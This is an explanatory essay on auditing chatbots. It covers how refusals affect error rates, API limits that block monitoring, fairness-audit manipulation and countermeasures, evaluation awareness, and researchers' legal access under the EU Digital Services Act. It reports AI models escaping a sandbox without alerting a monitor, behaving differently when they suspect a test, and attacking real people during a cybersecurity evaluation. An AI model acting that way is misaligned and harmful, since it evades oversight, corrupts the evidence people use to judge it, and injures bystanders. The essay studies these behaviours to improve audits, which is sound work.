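A refusal is a result if an ordinary user asking the same question would also have received it. "I can't help with that" is usually a result. An error caused by the script sending requests too quickly is missing data, because an ordinary user would have got an answer. A blank reply from a filter is a result if the filter blocks the question for everyone, but missing data if it blocks only the auditor's account.

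Even when refusals are treated as results, the auditor has to decide whether to include them in the denominator of the error rate. Suppose a chatbot refuses 400 of 1,000 questions about an election and makes false statements in 60 of its 600 answers. Its error rate is 6 per cent of all questions but 10 per cent of answers. An update that made it refuse more often could reduce the first figure without making its answers more accurate, so an audit should report both.

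Leaving out refusals can change a headline figure considerably. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often models could escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what software can do, without alerting a monitor. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 per cent of its attempts in the weakest sandbox, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of all runs with Mythos 5.2. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in 0.36 × 45 = 16 per cent of all runs there. The 45 per cent is the better measure of what the model can do when it tries, while the 16 per cent estimates how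 often it escaped undetected in the test.

### The 16-token minimum

A company can also make a measurement impossible without blocking the auditor. Chauvin and colleagues monitored APIs by requesting a single token and recording its log-probabilities. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began to reject such requests if they were sent through the reseller OpenRouter. The error message gave 16 tokens as the minimum output. OpenAI's own API still accepted single-token requests.

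Nobody has established why the minimum appeared. A company that wanted to stop outside monitoring would be unlikely to have left its own API open, so a technical reason seems at least as likely. Either way, the auditor's hourly series breaks off. An auditor could restart it by requesting 16 tokens and using only the first. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues assumed, this would raise the cost of a year's monitoring from 14 cents to about $1.70. The minimum was a small obstacle, but a company that stopped returning log-probabilities would end this kind of monitoring.

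### Special answers for auditors

A fixed monitoring prompt is easy to recognise, since few users send the letter "x" every hour. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a company could keep its responses to such prompts constant while changing everything else, or store the old log-probabilities and return them. They do not report having seen this. They think it would be risky for the company, because other prompts could reveal the inconsistency, and discovery would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

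The theory of audits that resist such manipulation comes mostly from research on fairness, where a model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and the auditor compares approval rates between two groups. Yan and Zhang's *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) considers a company that changes its model after the audit but keeps the model's answers to the audited questions the same. An audit is manipulation-proof if no such change could move the difference between the groups far from the auditor's estimate. This works when the auditor knows that the model belongs to a limited class, because the audited answers then limit what the model's other answers can be. A chatbot is so flexible that its answers to 400 prompts hardly limit how it can answer the next one.

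A company that manipulates its answers during an audit may need to change only a few to pass. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit of 400 cases, 200 from each group. Changing one answer moves that group's approval rate by half a percentage point. If the gap between the groups is 11 points and the legal limit is 10, changing two answers is enough.

Their remedy is to hide from the company which cases the auditor will use. The company first answers a much longer list of cases and commits to those answers. The auditor then retrieves a random part of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the company from learning which answers the auditor has read. Suppose the list has 4,000 cases and the auditor reads 400. The gap in a random 400 can easily differ from the gap in the whole list by 5 points or more. To be 95 per cent sure of passing, the company would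 have to reduce the gap in the whole list to about 2 points, which takes roughly 175 changes if approval rates are near a half. If the auditor used all 4,000 answers and the company knew it, about 20 changes would be enough.

The extra changes make the company easier to catch. An auditor who knows some of the true answers from another source can include those cases as secret checks. With 20 such checks, the chance of finding a changed answer is about 10 per cent when the company changes 2 answers in 400, and about 60 per cent when it changes 175 in 4,000. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) also relies on data the auditor holds independently. As Godinot and colleagues note, this works only if the company does not know exactly what the auditor knows.

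Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who sees only an interface the company provides for audits cannot detect a manipulation that passes the fairness test. They propose comparing that interface with a second source that the company cannot adjust for the auditor, even if the two match imperfectly. In their experiment with census data, the two sources matched in 94.2 per cent of cases. At that rate, the auditor should expect about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons if the company is honest, and about 19 if it has altered a tenth of the answers.

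The auditor has to know how many mismatches to expect from an honest company, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that the company must not influence that figure. This is a problem for chatbots because API and app answers differ for many ordinary reasons, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the difference should be. The difference therefore cannot serve as evidence of manipulation. A better test is to compare the rates for the auditor's accounts with those for recruited users who ask the same questions in the same app with personalisation off. If the rates are the same, the company is probably not treating the auditor's accounts differently.

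### Models that suspect a test

A company can give an auditor special treatment only if it recognises the account or the query. A model can react to the text alone, so changing accounts doesn't help. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, in 96 per cent of cases. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

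Suspicion biases an audit only if it changes behaviour. Let s be the share of audit queries in which the model suspects a test and u the share in real use. If the rate of some behaviour is r₁ with suspicion and r₀ without it, and the audit otherwise matches real use, the bias is

(s − u)(r₁ − r₀)

Suppose a system shows a harmful behaviour in 20 per cent of conversations when it doesn't suspect an audit and 10 per cent when it does, and that it suspects an audit in 1 per cent of real conversations. If it is suspicious in 96 per cent of audit conversations, the audit's estimate is 9.5 percentage points too low. If it is suspicious in 16 per cent, the estimate is 1.5 points too low. If suspicion has no effect on the behaviour, the bias is zero even at 96 per cent.

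Measurements of the effect differ in direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings, restrictions and similar obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six models handled them worse in the tests, so the tests made the agents look less safe than they were. Telling the model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

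In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for Fable 5.1 hardly changed (57 and 53 per cent). Peralice calls the results very tentative, and the chart covers only one task. The results do not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

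Anthropic's audits suggest that suspicion often affects what its models do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a score of 6 or more out of 10 for 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic defines such a score as meaning that researchers could connect the model's internal signs of awareness to a specific choice. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without those estimates, an outsider cannot correct the results.

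Outside auditors are even less able to measure suspicion, because they cannot inspect a closed model's internal state and often cannot see its full reasoning. Even the full reasoning would not be enough, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 did not always verbalise its awareness.

### Which scripted queries are most exposed

The 96 per cent figure comes from an alignment evaluation, so it is weak evidence about a script that asks a chatbot about voting hours. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a newsletter article, puts unspoken suspicion in Claude models at 16 per cent in safety tests, 26 per cent in coding benchmarks and less than 1 per cent in normal use. Coding benchmarks contain nothing alarming, so presumably the models react to the artificial format or were trained on similar problems.

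According to *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Mythos Preview expressed suspicion most clearly in extreme scenarios, such as being told that a misaligned AI had stolen it, and in scenarios designed to signal a test. Auditors who invent dramatic conversations to provoke rare failures are therefore probably easier to recognise than those who ask for film recommendations. Questions copied from published benchmarks can also reveal an audit, and so may unusual instructions, such as the request for a single number from 0 to 100 that Scarso and colleagues used to test Grok.

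Prompts that real people wrote are safer, and replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, should be safer still. Invented tests can also be realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), models played research assistants inside an AI company. When asked to tell the resulting transcripts from records of real deployment, the models did little better than chance.

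An auditor can check a set of prompts in a similar way, by mixing them with prompts from a public log and asking a model which ones look like tests. The auditor can then rewrite the most artificial prompts in a user's style and compare the answers. If the measured rates stay the same, recognition probably matters little for that audit. If they change, the cause may be either recognition or the new wording.

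Harmful behaviour is informative even when the model suspects a test, so an auditor should not dismiss a harmful answer because the model called the situation a test. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Good behaviour from a suspicious model is weaker evidence, since the model might behave differently with a user.

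### Legal access

Most outside auditors depend on the company's permission, and those who break its terms of service can lose their accounts partway through an audit. Because many developers' terms restrict or may discourage outside evaluation, Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for benchmarking in the public interest. Even a government institute may not get to test every model. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without the institute's tests, the first time it had done so.

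*Post-Post-API Age* (2025) explains that Article 40(12) of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to publicly available data, while Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers obtain internal data. Researchers outside the EU can also apply, but all applicants must belong to a research institution and show that the data are necessary and proportionate. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), vetted status covers only the project the researcher applied for.

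These rights may not cover a chatbot, because Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. A chatbot that searches the web might qualify as a search engine, and one built into a designated social network might fall under that network's obligations. A chatbot available only through an API probably fits neither category. Auditors have to check each service's designation, since a developer's social network may be covered while its separate chat app is not.

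Where Article 40(4) does apply, a researcher could use it to request data that querying cannot provide, such as the dates of updates, the share of use in each language, or a random sample of conversations without personal details. Article 40(12) would help less, because most conversations with chatbots are not public.

Getting the data is difficult in practice. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) points out that the research must concern systemic risks to the EU, a term whose legal meaning is still uncertain, and that researchers must request specific data without knowing what the company stores. The EU adopted detailed rules for the procedure in July 2025. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that researchers still need data to win funding, and funding to complete the application for data.

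A formal application also tells the company who is studying it and what the study is about. This matters little for records of answers given to users before the application, because the company didn't know then that a researcher would ask for them. It matters more if the company sets up a special interface for the researcher's queries. An auditor with access to both the older records and such an interface could use the records as the second source that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend, as long as the system has not changed since.
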